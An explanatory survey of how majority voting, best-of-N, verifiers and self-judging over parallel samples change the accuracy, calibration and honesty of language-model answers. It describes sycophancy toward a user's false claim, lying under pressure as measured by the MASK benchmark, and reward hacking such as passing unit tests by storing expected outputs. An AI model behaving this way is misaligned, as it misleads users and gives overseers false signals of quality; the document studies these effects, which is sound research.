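# How combining parallel samples changes the honesty and calibration of AI answers

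## Sampling many answers and returning one

Parallel sampling means asking a language model the same question several times and returning one answer to the user. A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to predict the next word. It picks words partly at random, so its answer to the same question can differ from run to run. Developers use the extra runs to raise accuracy in mathematics, programming and factual questions, but these runs take more computing time.

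*A Survey on Test-Time Scaling in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) groups this method with other techniques that use more computation when answering instead of during training. According to the survey, the method succeeds only if at least one of the answers is right and the selection procedure finds it. A poor selection procedure can return a false answer more often than the model would have given it in a single try. Whether this happens depends on the procedure and on the type of fault, such as overconfidence or deference to a user's mistakes.

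A *single sample* is one answer drawn from the model and returned unchanged. It is the baseline for every comparison. When a model produces N answers to the same prompt, each is a *candidate*, and the *selection rule* is the procedure that turns the N candidates into one returned answer. The model generates each candidate without access to the others, unlike in debate, where models respond to each other's arguments.

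### Where the differences come from

A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax formula turns these logits into probabilities. The program draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. An early draw can change everything after it, so one attempt at a word problem may open with an equation and another with a guess, and the two may reach different answers.

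Temperature is the setting that controls how random the draw is. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) gives the standard formula, in which t is the temperature and uᵢ is the logit of token i:

p(i) = exp(uᵢ / t) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ / t)

If a model is choosing between two tokens with logits 2 and 1, it picks the first 73% of the time at a temperature of 1, 88% at 0.5 and 62% at 2. Lower temperatures therefore favour likely tokens, which improves the quality of the text but reduces its variety. In tests of Llama2-7b, a small model from Meta, on a set of science questions, *p-less Sampling* (2025) found that higher temperatures made answers more diverse but less accurate. Raising the temperature to get more varied candidates is therefore likely to make them worse too.

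Temperature can also affect answers less than the formula suggests. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026) tested story generation under twenty combinations of temperature and top-p, a related setting that cuts off unlikely words. Only one model's output changed appreciably, and that model had been trained on example replies but had gone through no later training stage. Its self-similarity score fell from 99.2 to 76.9 as the temperature rose from 0.2 to 1.0. This is at most suggestive for factual questions, which are very different from stories. Some models do not let developers set the temperature. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* instructs developers to leave the temperature setting out of their requests, and in 2025 Microsoft listed temperature among the settings that OpenAI's reasoning models on its cloud service did not support.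 Even where the setting exists, a temperature of zero does not guarantee identical answers, as Anthropic warned in its developer documentation.

### Independent draws from a shared source

Candidates are independent given the model and the prompt. Knowing the first candidate doesn't help predict the second, because each run makes its own random draws. But every run uses the same weights, the numbers that hold what the model learned in training, and starts from the same prompt, including any false claim it contains. The candidates can therefore share a bias, just as independent throws of a loaded die favour the same face.

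In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) collected 2.51 million answers from 15 openly available models to 529 Fermi questions, which ask for quantities that people can only estimate. They split the error of each answer into the model's average error on that question and a remainder particular to that answer. The remainders of answers from the same run had correlations between -0.010 and +0.032 across models, close to the zero expected if they were independent. Across the whole set of questions, however, the errors of two answers from the same model correlated at 0.906, because a model that overestimated a quantity in one answer tended to overestimate it in the others.

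N correlated answers are worth N / (1 + (N - 1)ρ) independent ones, where ρ is their correlation across questions. With N = 30 and ρ = 0.906, that is about 1.1. Averaging thirty answers cut the typical error by a median of 1.7%, but would have cut it by 74 to 79% if the errors had scattered evenly around the truth. Raising the temperature changed the error of the average by about 1% at most. The models were small, between 3 and 72 billion parameters, and averaging estimates differs from choosing among answers, so the figure of 1.1 should not be applied to a large model doing algebra.

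The same experiment also showed an effect of prompt wording. Some runs used a revised prompt, and all the answers in a run shared the same prompt. As a result, when Fortuna and Bertalanič ignored the differences between runs, the remainders of one model's answers correlated at 0.65.

Sampling answers independently still has some benefit. *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* (2026) contrasts it with a method that uses less compute, which checks a single chain of reasoning at several points to see whether its answer has stopped changing. Those checks share most of their history, so if the history is wrong, they are all wrong. Separate chains can outvote a mistake that only one of them made, but not one that most of them make.

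### The running question and its coverage

In a hypothetical example, a user asks what year a local bridge opened and adds that it was surely 1932, when the right answer is 1937. Of the model's individual samples, 30% give 1937, 55% repeat the user's 1932, and 15% are spread across other years.

*Coverage*, which many papers call pass@N, is the share of questions on which at least one of N candidates is right. For a single question, it is the probability that a batch of N candidates contains a right answer. A candidate is wrong with probability 0.7, so four are all wrong with probability 0.7^4, or 24%, and coverage at N = 4 is 76%. By the same arithmetic, the user's false claim is missing from a batch of four only 4% of the time.

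| Candidates (N) | At least one gives 1937 | At least one gives 1932 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 55% |
| 2 | 51% | 80% |
| 4 | 76% | 96% |
| 8 | 94% | 99.8% |

A larger batch is therefore more likely to contain the right answer, and it is almost certain to contain the tempting wrong one too.

Average accuracy over many questions is not enough to work out coverage. Suppose a test has two questions, and a model gets each right 30% of the time. Its coverage at N = 4 is 76%. A model that gets the first question right 60% of the time and the second never has the same average accuracy, but its coverage is 49%, because extra candidates don't help with the second question.

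Coverage is the upper limit on the accuracy of any rule that picks one of the candidates, and the returned answer may be right much less often. *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (2026) includes a pilot on 16 problems. A single answer scored 62.5% and a majority vote over three scored 56.2%, but at least one of the three was right on 81% of the problems. The difference between the single answer and the vote is only one problem, which means little. The gap between the vote and coverage is four problems, which is harder to dismiss.

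Published test results mix the two kinds of figure. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), which compares AI companies' safety tests, lists one company's hacking exercises as pass@12, which counts a success if any of twelve attempts worked. It lists the same company's multiple-choice questions on biological risk as consensus@32, which counts only the answer that won a vote among thirty-two.

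### Four selection rules

*Majority vote* returns the most frequent final answer, even if fewer than half of the samples gave it. It is also called self-consistency, after the method in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022), which samples several chains of reasoning and counts only their final answers. The *agreement rate* is the share of samples that gave the winning answer.

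The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) justifies voting on the grounds that many lines of reasoning lead to the same correct answer, while mistaken ones tend to lead to different wrong answers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out that, when errors are scattered this way, voting can return the correct answer even if the model is right only 30% of the time. The model is also right 30% of the time on the running question, but its wrong answers cluster on 1932, so a vote over many candidates will return 1932.

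In *self-judging*, the model that wrote the candidate answers also chooses among them, by scoring them or comparing them with one another. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) tested an early version by asking models for the probability that a sampled answer was true. Without worked examples in the prompt, those probabilities were poorly calibrated and mostly close to 50%.

A *verifier* is a check outside the generating model that accepts or rejects a candidate. It can be unit tests for a program, a proof checker or a separately trained model. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) describes a verifier by the rates at which it accepts correct candidates and wrong ones. A wrong candidate that the verifier accepts is a *false positive*.

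A *reward model* gives each answer a score, usually after training on human judgements of which of two answers is better. *Best-of-N* samples N answers and returns the one with the highest score. Because the score is an imperfect measure of quality, making N too large can lower the quality of the returned answer, an effect called overoptimization.

These rules overlap. Many systems use a verifier's score in the best-of-N manner, according to *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, and *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026) combines comparisons by prompted models with a vote. One practical difference is that majority voting works against rare answers, while a judge, a verifier or a reward model can return a candidate that appeared only once. These methods can therefore benefit from high coverage, but they can also return a rare bad answer that happens to score well.

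### Accuracy and honesty

*Accuracy* is agreement with the truth. *Honesty* here means saying what one believes, without false certainty. An answer can have either property without the other, and the MASK benchmark measures them separately.

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, define a lie as a statement that contradicts the speaker's belief and aims to make the listener accept it. As a behavioural proxy for a model's belief, they use the answer it gives consistently when nothing pushes it towards a falsehood. Each of their 1,500 test cases has a factual proposition with a known answer, a neutral question about it, and a "pressure prompt" that gives the model a reason to state something false. They ask the neutral question three times, and for yes-or-no propositions they add two indirect questions. A second model extracts the claim from each reply, and a program compares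 the claims. They count the model as inaccurate if its belief differs from the truth, and as lying if its statement under pressure differs from its belief. If the neutral answers disagree with one another, they record "no belief" and count no lie.

Across 27 models, those trained with more computation tended to be more accurate (a correlation of 0.87) but less honest (-0.60). The models date from early 2025 or before, so their individual scores are out of date, but the result shows that inferring one measure from the other can be misleading.

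The 55% of samples that repeat the user's answer of 1932 may be honest mistakes, if the model learned the wrong year in training. They look much more like lies if the model answers 1937 every time the user offers no opinion and switches to 1932 when the user suggests it. Even then, the user's remark might have changed the model's belief. For this reason, Ren and colleagues left out prompts that offer new evidence.

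The model may also have no settled belief. If neutral questioning produced the same 30/55/15 split, three answers in a row would agree only about 19% of the time, and the benchmark would usually record no belief. A model in that state that flatly asserts 1932 is not lying by MASK's definition, but it is claiming a certainty it lacks.

Most studies of selection rules measure accuracy, sycophancy or confidence. Few measure lying, which would require separately measuring what the model believes on every question.

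### Calibration, sycophancy and reward hacking

*Calibration* is the match between confidence and accuracy. When a well-calibrated model gives answers with 80% confidence, 80% of them are right. The confidence may be a number the model states or one computed externally, such as the agreement rate.

The usual measure is *expected calibration error* (ECE). It sorts n answers into groups with similar confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighting each group g by its size:

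ECE = Σ (n_g / n) × |accuracy_g - confidence_g|

Suppose a model gives ten answers, each with 90% confidence, and five are right. All ten fall in one confidence group with an accuracy of 0.5, so the ECE is |0.5 - 0.9| = 0.4. ECE does not distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence, so it would also be 0.4 if the model had given each answer 10% confidence. A model can also have a low ECE without being accurate. If it attached 30% confidence to every sample on the bridge question, its ECE would be zero, but it would still be wrong 70% of the time. The more dangerous case is a *confident error*, a wrong answer with high agreement, a high score or high stated confidence.

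*Sycophancy* is agreeing with a user's stated or implied belief when it is false. The rate in the running example is 55%, but some of that agreement may be coincidence. A model that had learned the wrong year would answer 1932 regardless of what the user said. Asking the same question without the user's remark shows how much of the 55% is due to the remark.

*Reward hacking* is getting a high score by exploiting flaws in the scoring instead of by giving a good answer. A program might pass its unit tests by storing the expected outputs, or a padded answer might win because the reward model scores longer answers higher. Selection can produce reward hacking without further training or anything resembling intent in the model. If one candidate in fifty happens to get a high score through such a flaw, best-of-N tends to select it.

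### Measuring amplification

*Amplification* is the rate of a fault in returned answers minus its rate in single samples, for the same model and prompts. A positive figure means the selection rule made the fault more common.

With four candidates for the bridge question, a perfect verifier would return 1937 whenever at least one candidate gave that answer. Otherwise, the system would return one of the wrong candidates at random. The error rate would fall from 70% to 24%, an amplification of -46 percentage points. The system would return the user's false claim about 19% of the time instead of 55%, so the amplification of sycophancy would be -36 points. A rule that always returned 1932 would have an amplification of sycophancy of +45 points, the maximum for this question.

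Each fault needs to be measured separately, because the same selection rule can reduce one and increase another. A reward model that favors assertive prose could return 1937 more often than a single sample does, while rejecting candidates in the same batch that expressed uncertainty.

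## Majority voting and shared mistakes

Majority voting needs no judge and no extra training, only a way to tell when two answers are the same. In symbols, the rule from *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* is as follows, with yᵢ for the final answer of candidate i:

returned answer = arg max over y of Σᵢ 1[yᵢ = y]

The bracket equals 1 when candidate i's answer is y and 0 otherwise, so the sum is the number of votes for y.

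In an early result reported in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, majority voting over 40 samples raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B model from 56.5% to 74.4% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The guide also lists steady improvement with more samples as a property of the method. On any one question, though, extra votes favour the answer the model is most likely to give, which may be wrong.

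### Convergence on the likeliest answer

Suppose a model gives answer A with probability a and answer B with a smaller probability b. Score each candidate +1 if it gives A, -1 if it gives B and 0 if it gives anything else. A gets more votes than B exactly when the scores add up to more than zero. The expected score of one candidate is a - b, which is positive, and the average of N independent scores gets closer to that figure as N grows. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on such averages, limits the chance that B draws level or wins:

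P(B gets at least as many votes as A) ≤ exp(-N(a - b)² / 2)

The right-hand side shrinks to zero as N grows. If A is the model's most likely answer, the same argument applies to A and each other answer, so the vote converges on A whether or not A is true.

In *Extending Test-Time Scaling*, Yu, Tan and colleagues (2025) state a theorem that if some wrong answer is more likely than the right one, the accuracy of the vote approaches zero as the number of candidate answers grows. On problem 3 of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, for example, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the wrong answer, 2, more often than the right answer, 4, and the vote became less accurate as they increased the number of candidates towards 30.

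On the bridge question, the most likely answer is the user's false claim. The table assumes that the scattered 15% are all different years and that the program breaks ties at random.

| Votes (N) | Returns 1932 (false) | Returns 1937 (right) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 30% |
| 3 | 64% | 27% |
| 5 | 73% | 26% |
| 25 | 92% | 8% |
| 101 | 99.8% | 0.2% |

Majority voting over 25 samples increases sycophancy by about 37 percentage points. At least one of the 25 samples contains the correct year 99.99% of the time, but that year almost always loses the vote.

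Near-ties take far more samples to settle. The bound depends on the square of the gap between the two answers' shares, so halving the gap means drawing about four times as many samples for the same certainty. If the model gave 1932 in 44% of samples and 1937 in 41%, a majority vote over 25 samples would return 1932 only about 56% of the time. Reaching 92% would take almost 1,900 samples.

The result of a majority vote depends on how the wrong answers are spread as well as on how often the model is right. *Which Answers Agree?* (2026) gives an example with 20 recorded responses, 12 of them wrong. A vote over nine of the 20 is right 20.5% of the time if the wrong responses all agree, and 97.8% of the time if they all differ. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) separates the correlation of correctness, which determines how many independent samples a batch is equivalent to, from the concentration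 of the answers, which determines what a vote selects. Reasoning before answering may make this concentration worse, as *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) found by comparing models with and without reasoning.

### When more votes help, hurt or change direction

A test contains many questions, and voting can help on some of them while it hurts on others. Liu (2026), in *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?*, works out the combined effect for questions with two possible answers. Let q be the probability that one sample is right on a given question. Going from 2n + 1 votes to 2n + 3 changes the accuracy on that question by

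C(2n+1, n+1) × [q(1 - q)]^(n+1) × (2q - 1)

where C(2n+1, n+1) is the number of ways to choose n + 1 votes out of 2n + 1. Two new votes can change the winner only if the old margin was a single vote, and the formula adds up the cases in which that happens. The last factor is positive when q is above one half and negative when it is below, so each question moves in one direction only. The middle factor determines how long the movement lasts. It fades quickly when q is near 0 or 1 and slowly when q is near one half.

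As a result, clear-cut questions dominate the effect of the first few votes, and near-tied questions dominate the effect of later ones. If the two groups pull in opposite directions, the accuracy of the whole test can turn around. In four of Liu's examples, a single sample is right 75% of the time, but the accuracy of the vote develops very differently:

| Mix of questions | 1 vote | 5 votes | 25 votes | Limit |
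|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% with q = 0.9, 30% with q = 0.4 | 75% | 78.9% | 74.6% | 70% |
| 58% always right, 21% with q = 0.6, 21% with q = 0.2 | 75% | 73.8% | 76.0% | 79.2% |
| 67% always right, 33% with q = 0.25 | 75% | 70.1% | 66.8% | 66.7% |
| 49% always right, 51% with q = 0.51 | 75% | 75.4% | 76.5% | 100% |

In the first row, accuracy on the easy questions gains almost all it can within five votes, while accuracy on the harder ones keeps falling. A developer who tested only five votes would therefore conclude that voting helps, even though a test with 25 would show no benefit. Accuracy in the last row would eventually reach 100%, but each of its near-tied questions needs about 4,100 votes before the vote is right 90% of the time. Liu proves that, without further assumptions, measuring accuracy at any fixed set of batch sizes cannot determine its limit.

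Such reversals also occur in practice. Liu cites earlier work in which GPT-3.5's accuracy on multiple-choice physics questions rose and then fell as researchers added votes.

With three or more possible answers, q alone no longer determines the outcome. A model might get a question right 40% of the time. If the other 60% all goes to one wrong answer, a vote over three samples is right 35% of the time, and its accuracy falls towards zero as samples are added. If the 60% splits evenly between two wrong answers, a vote over three samples is right 42% of the time, and its accuracy rises towards 100%.

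### Losses behind a higher average

Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, measured on how many questions majority voting makes a correct answer less likely. Bahuguna drew about 64 samples per question from each of two small models on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 four-option questions in graduate-level biology, chemistry and physics. A majority vote over 64 samples was less likely to be right than a single sample on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and 65.7% for Llama-3-8B. Overall accuracy still rose, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama.

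Both results can hold because the gains were larger than the losses. Voting hurts on a question when a wrong answer gets the most votes. The right answer then has less than half of the samples, so the loss stays below 50 percentage points. A right answer can win with little more than a quarter of the samples if the other three options split the rest about evenly, so the gain can approach 75 points. Bahuguna's largest losses were 47 points for Qwen and 46 for Llama, and the largest gains were 66 for Qwen and 70 for Llama.

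The headline figure of 56.6% is less bad than it sounds. When a model is right in a third of its samples, its most common answer to many questions is wrong. On those questions, voting mostly removes the occasional lucky success, which lowers accuracy only slightly but makes the error consistent. A user who asks again will get the same wrong answer, backed by the most votes.

Bahuguna fixed the hypotheses in advance and tested them on 151 of the questions. Voting hurt Qwen on 60.3% of these questions and Llama on 65.6%. Qwen's overall accuracy on them was 31.8% both with and without voting. The Llama result is weaker evidence, since Llama's accuracy on single samples is barely above the 25% that guessing would achieve.

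Voting only where it helps would avoid the losses. A rule that used the right answers to choose the best number of votes for each question would reach 48.6% accuracy for Qwen and 44.0% for Llama, although these figures are somewhat too high because the rule was chosen and scored on the same samples. Bahuguna tried two rules that do not need the right answers, one based on agreement among the first few samples and one on the probabilities of their tokens. Neither changed accuracy by more than 0.2 points compared with always voting over 64 samples. Samples that disagreed with the leading answer did not show low confidence either. In a further run with Qwen, the option letter chosen in such a sample was typically at least 780 million times as probable as the next most likely letter.

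In *When Self-Consistency Hurts*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) used a different baseline, the greedy answer, which a model gives by taking the most likely token at every step. They tested two models of about a billion parameters or fewer, each at two levels of numerical precision, on two sets of mathematics problems. Voting over five samples changed the greedy answer from right to wrong on 3 to 10.5% of all problems and from wrong to right on 4 to 12.5%. Accuracy rose by 1.5 to 7 percentage points in seven of the eight comparisons and fell by 3 in the eighth.

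Before voting, the models got most of these problems wrong, so the share of *right* answers that voting overturned is much higher, ranging from 11% to 56%. The 56% comes from the comparison in which accuracy fell, where voting lost 14 of the 25 problems that the greedy answer got right and gained only 8 others. The net loss was six problems out of 200 in a single run, so chance may explain it.

Most of these losses are unlike the one on the bridge question. In 80 to 90% of them, the winning answer had at most two of the five votes, and in 42 to 67%, the right answer was in the batch but wasn't chosen. A strong shared mistake would have put four or five votes on the same wrong answer, so this pattern suggests small batches with scattered answers more than a shared mistake. Yang and colleagues expect larger batches to reduce such losses but did not test this.

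A method that overrules the majority vote can also introduce new errors, even when it improves overall accuracy. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) therefore counts the errors these methods correct separately from the ones they introduce. It finds that methods with similar accuracy gains can introduce different numbers of new errors.

### Questions without an easy check

*Consensus is Not Verification* (Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether voting makes models more truthful when no program can readily check the answer. The International Conference on Machine Learning lists the paper under a later title, *Truthfulness Does Not Scale Like Reasoning*. The experiment used five openly available models with 4 to 235 billion parameters, and four sets of questions with two possible answers. One set had 35 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert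 knowledge. The other three, with 100 questions each, were BoolQ on facts, Com2Sense on common sense, and a new set on events after the models' training data ended.

For each question they drew 25 samples per model at each of two temperatures, and compared five ways of combining them:

- Majority vote.
- The answer with the highest stated confidence.
- A vote weighted by stated confidence.
- A vote weighted by how popular each response predicted its answer would be.
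- The "surprisingly popular" rule, which picks the answer that gets more votes than the respondents predicted.

The last rule comes from research on human crowds. Suppose 80% of people answer "yes" when asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, but people predict on average that 92% will. "No" is then more popular than expected, and it is the right answer. The rule works if a minority knows the truth and knows that most people don't.

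None of the five rules consistently beat a single sample. The results for the plain majority vote at a temperature of 1 were as follows:

| Questions | Single sample, range across models | Vote over 25, range across models | Change for individual models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 10 to 28% | 9 to 29% | -3.1 to +1.6 points |
| BoolQ | 61 to 80% | 61 to 80% | -0.1 to +5.9 points |
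| Forecasting | 49 to 53% | 45 to 54% | -3.9 to +1.2 points |
| Com2Sense (four models) | 52 to 76% | 28 to 77% | -23.8 to +1.5 points |

The first three rows rule out a large benefit but do not show harm. With 100 questions, the margin of error on each vote's accuracy is roughly 8 to 10 points either way, and with 35 it is usually wider.

The Com2Sense row is hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper, although it looks like strong evidence of amplified error. Three of the four models lost nearly the same amount, between 23 and 24 points. For voting to lower scores that much, many of the questions it got wrong must have been fairly close, with about a third or more of the samples giving the right answer. On such questions, the winning answer should often change in a new batch of 25 samples. But when Denisov-Blanch and colleagues compared the batches from the two temperatures, the winning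 answer on Com2Sense changed in only 1.5% of cases. A fault in how the program read or counted the answers may explain part of the drop.

The "surprisingly popular" rule did badly on Humanity's Last Exam, where picking the opposite of its choice was right 80% of the time. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues conclude that the rule's signal tended to favour wrong answers. But the models were right on at most 28% of single samples, so reversing almost any rule would have scored well. The exam's makers had also screened out questions that leading models of the time could answer, which favours questions with a tempting wrong answer.

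Denisov-Blanch and colleagues attribute the lack of benefit to shared errors, both within and between models. Across all four sets, raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1 changed the winning answer in only 2.9% of cases. Pooling the five models, for 125 votes per question, produced no consistent gain either. To test whether models agree only because they learned the same facts and myths, the researchers gave them 10,000 strings of 32 random characters and told them to choose A, B, C or D. No choice was right, but some pairs of models still made correlated choices (up to 0.35), so shared knowledge can't fully explain the agreement. This test is more informative about pooling different models than about sampling one model repeatedly, because samples from the same model necessarily share a bias.

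Voting has its best record in mathematics. On five of the six 2025 Olympiad problems, Yu and colleagues raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's success rate from 32% (8 of 25 trials) with single answers to 48% (12 of 25) with a vote over 15 answers. The comparison excludes the sixth problem, which asked for a proof and had no short answer to vote on. With that problem included, single answers scored 26.7%.

Data from Denisov-Blanch and colleagues suggest that majority voting works in mathematics when the model's most frequent answer is usually right. On 128 problems from the MATH benchmark, with 200 samples each, the most frequent answer was wrong on only 4 to 26% of problems, depending on the model. Where it was wrong, 65 to 87% of the wrong responses gave the same answer. On the harder AIME competition problems, the most frequent answer was wrong on 4 to 76%. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues attribute the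 success in mathematics to verifiers that filter out wrong answers, but that cannot explain gains from a plain majority vote, which uses no verifier.

The experiment's yes-or-no format also means it can't show how often open questions produce mistakes that most samples share. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues call this format the most favourable setting for voting, but Liu's results suggest otherwise. With only two options, every wrong vote goes to the same answer. Wrong votes on an open question, such as the year of the bridge, can be split among many answers, so a right answer with 30% of the samples may still win. The experiment is still good evidence that voting fails to correct a mistake that most samples share.

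### A false claim in the prompt

A false claim in the prompt raises the probability of one particular wrong answer in every draw. Voting cannot average out this bias, because more samples only give a more precise estimate of the raised probability.

Suppose that without the user's remark, the model would give 1937 in 60% of samples and 1932, the user's claim, in 10%, with the rest scattered. The remark then raises the rate of 1932 from 10% to 55% in single samples, and from almost zero to 92% in votes over 25 samples. Voting would have reduced a weaker effect. If the remark had moved the split to 50% for 1937 and 25% for 1932, the vote would have returned 1932 only about 7% of the time.

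Voting therefore amplifies sycophancy on questions where the user's claim becomes the most likely answer and suppresses it on the others. A model's average rate of sycophancy is not enough to determine which effect is larger. If a model repeats the user's claim in 40% of samples on every question and gives the right answer in 55%, a large vote removes nearly all of the sycophancy. If it always repeats the claim on 40% of questions and never on the rest, the rate stays at 40% after voting.

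A flaw in the prompt should be much less damaging if it does not point to one wrong answer. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* reports a test with random numbers in the reasoning of the prompt's worked examples. This lowered the accuracy of Google's LaMDA-137B from 17.1% to 14.9%, and a vote over 40 samples then raised it to 23.4%. Voting also helps when the examples are sound, so the test does not show how much of the damage voting repaired.

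Hardly any studies have directly measured how voting affects sycophancy. The closest experiment is in *MONICA* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which used a vote over five samples as a baseline for its method of steering a model away from sycophancy while it reasons. The multiple-choice questions included a cue that pointed to a wrong option: a user's suggestion, an answer listed in metadata, a notice that the answer had leaked, or code that checked for the wrong option.

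When a user suggested a wrong answer, majority voting chose that answer on 42% of GPQA questions, 38% of questions about moral scenarios and 5% of AIME problems, averaged over three small reasoning models. Hu and colleagues do not report how often single samples matched the suggestion, so it is unknown how much, if at all, voting amplified sycophancy.

They do compare accuracy with and without voting, for one model with 8 billion parameters on the moral scenarios:

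| False cue | Single sample | Vote over five |
|---|---|---|
| User's suggestion | 38.1% | 42.0% |
| Notice of a leaked answer | 31.2% | 34.1% |
| Answer in metadata | 41.6% | 35.5% |
| Code that checks the answer | 46.3% | 44.5% |

Voting helped slightly with the cue that most resembles ordinary sycophancy and hurt most with the metadata cue. These results fit a threshold that only some questions cross, but one small model is not enough to establish a pattern. A proper test would measure how often the false claim appears in single samples and in majority votes on the same questions.

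### Faithfulness of the reasoning

Majority voting can return a correct answer with an explanation that played no part in producing it. Researchers call reasoning *faithful* if it reflects how the model reached its answer. In *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?*, Mehta (2026) tested whether faithfulness changes with the number of samples, N, using four models, 100 GSM8K problems and N values of 1, 5 and 20. For each chain of reasoning, Mehta also asked the model for the answer alone. Mehta counted the chain as faithful if the two answers differed, because the reasoning seemed to have changed the result.

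| Model | Faithful chains at N = 1, 5, 20 | Accuracy at N = 1, 5, 20 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 54%, 51%, 50% | 78%, 90%, 86% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27%, 89%, 66% | 78%, 74%, 74% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 44%, 48%, 54% | 98%, 99%, 98% |
| Gemini-3-flash | 26%, 21%, 22% | 81%, 86%, 83% |

Mehta concludes that the effect depends on the model and suggests that Claude Opus 4.5 "overthinks" when it produces several chains, but the design does not support this. Each chain is an independent draw from the same prompt, and Mehta scored all of them, not only those behind the winning answer. The average score should therefore be the same whether the batch has 1, 5 or 20 chains. A jump from 27% to 89% must have another cause, such as a fault in how the program read the short answers. Two leading models of the time were only 78% accurate on school mathematics, which also suggests that the program misread answers.

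Another weakness of the probe is that it counts a chain as faithful when the reasoning turns a right answer into a wrong one, and as unfaithful when careful reasoning leads to the answer the model would have given without it. To find out whether voting favours faithful reasoning, a researcher would have to compare the chains that support the winning answer with all the chains in the batch, preferably using more than one probe.

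## Agreement between samples as a measure of confidence

The votes that decide which answer to return can also indicate how much to trust it. If eight of ten samples give the same answer, the agreement rate is 80%, and many systems use that figure as a measure of confidence. They may show the answer when agreement is high, and refuse to answer or pass the question to a larger model when it is low. Some researchers instead score a particular answer by the share of other samples that match it.

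The agreement rate estimates the probability that the model gives the winning answer to this prompt. Small batches overstate that probability, because the winner is whichever answer happened to appear most often in the batch. On the bridge question, the most likely answer, 1932, has a probability of 55%, but the average agreement rate is 100% for one sample, 66% for three and 56% for 25.

A vote over 25 samples usually returns the user's false year, 1932, but the user would be able to see from an agreement rate of around 55% that the model often gives other answers. The user can't see this from a single sample, and would get no warning from the agreement rate if their remark led the model to answer 1932 in nearly every sample.

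### Comparing answers by meaning

A program can easily count matching years or option letters, but two sentences can say the same thing in different words. *Semantic entropy* therefore measures disagreement in meaning. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) describes calculating it by sampling several answers, grouping them by meaning, and calculating how spread out they are across the groups.

A second, smaller model groups the answers by estimating whether one implies another. Two answers share a cluster if each implies the other. For example, "The bridge opened in 1937" and "It was 1937" share a cluster. "It opened in the 1930s" follows from both but implies neither, so it gets its own cluster. According to *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026), the version that Farquhar and colleagues published in 2024 compares each new answer with one representative of each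 cluster and starts a new cluster if none matches.

*Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) gives the formula for k samples, where p(c) is the share of samples in cluster c:

H = -Σ p(c) log p(c)

Dividing H by log k puts it on a scale from 0, when all the answers mean the same, to 1, when they all differ. If 20 samples on the bridge question give 1932 eleven times, 1937 six times and three other years once each, the result is 0.38. Swapping the counts for 1932 and 1937 would not change the result, because the formula uses only the sizes of the clusters. Twenty identical answers score 0 whether they are all right or all wrong. Semantic entropy and the agreement rate therefore measure how spread out a model's answers are, and they indicate accuracy only to the extent that right answers are less spread out than wrong ones.

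### Where agreement tracks accuracy

On some tests, samples agree much more when the answer is right. Oh and Lee (2025), in *Latent Self-Consistency for Reliable Majority-Set Selection in Short- and Long-Answer Reasoning*, sampled ten answers per question and used the agreement rate as confidence. The expected calibration error was 0.076 on the MATH benchmark and 0.044 on TriviaQA, so confidence and accuracy differed by an average of 4 to 8 percentage points. For free text, they had the model produce a numerical summary of each answer and measured how similar the summaries were. This measure was less well calibrated, with errors of 0.170 on programming tasks and 0.217 on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions.

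Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026), in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, ran a broader test on 36 pairings of a model and a question set, using nine models that write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. Agreement with 100 further samples had an average calibration error of 0.090, compared with 0.197 for a score based on the probabilities of all the tokens in the response, including the reasoning, and 0.268 for the confidence the models stated in words.

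Zollo and colleagues also used AUROC to measure how well each score separates right answers from wrong ones. AUROC is the chance that a random right answer has a higher score than a random wrong one, with ties counting as half. It is 0.5 for a useless score and 1 for a perfect one. Agreement reached 0.836, and neither of the other two scores exceeded 0.66. Agreement was much better calibrated in mathematics (0.037) than on general questions (0.144).

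Agreement can be well calibrated for one model and poorly calibrated for another on the same test. Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, also used TriviaQA and ten samples per question. The calibration error ranged from 0.065 for Llama-3.2-3B to 0.303 for Gemma-3-4B, a small model from Google. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions chosen to be hard for leading models, the error was 0.170 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.220 for GPT-4.1.

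When Wang and Stengel-Eskin increased the number of samples from ten to 100 for one model, calibration hardly improved, because extra samples do not remove a bias that all of them share. Even with 100 samples, 17% of all pairs of questions had the same agreement score. This would happen if about four in ten questions shared one score, presumably 100%, in which case agreement could not rank those questions against each other.

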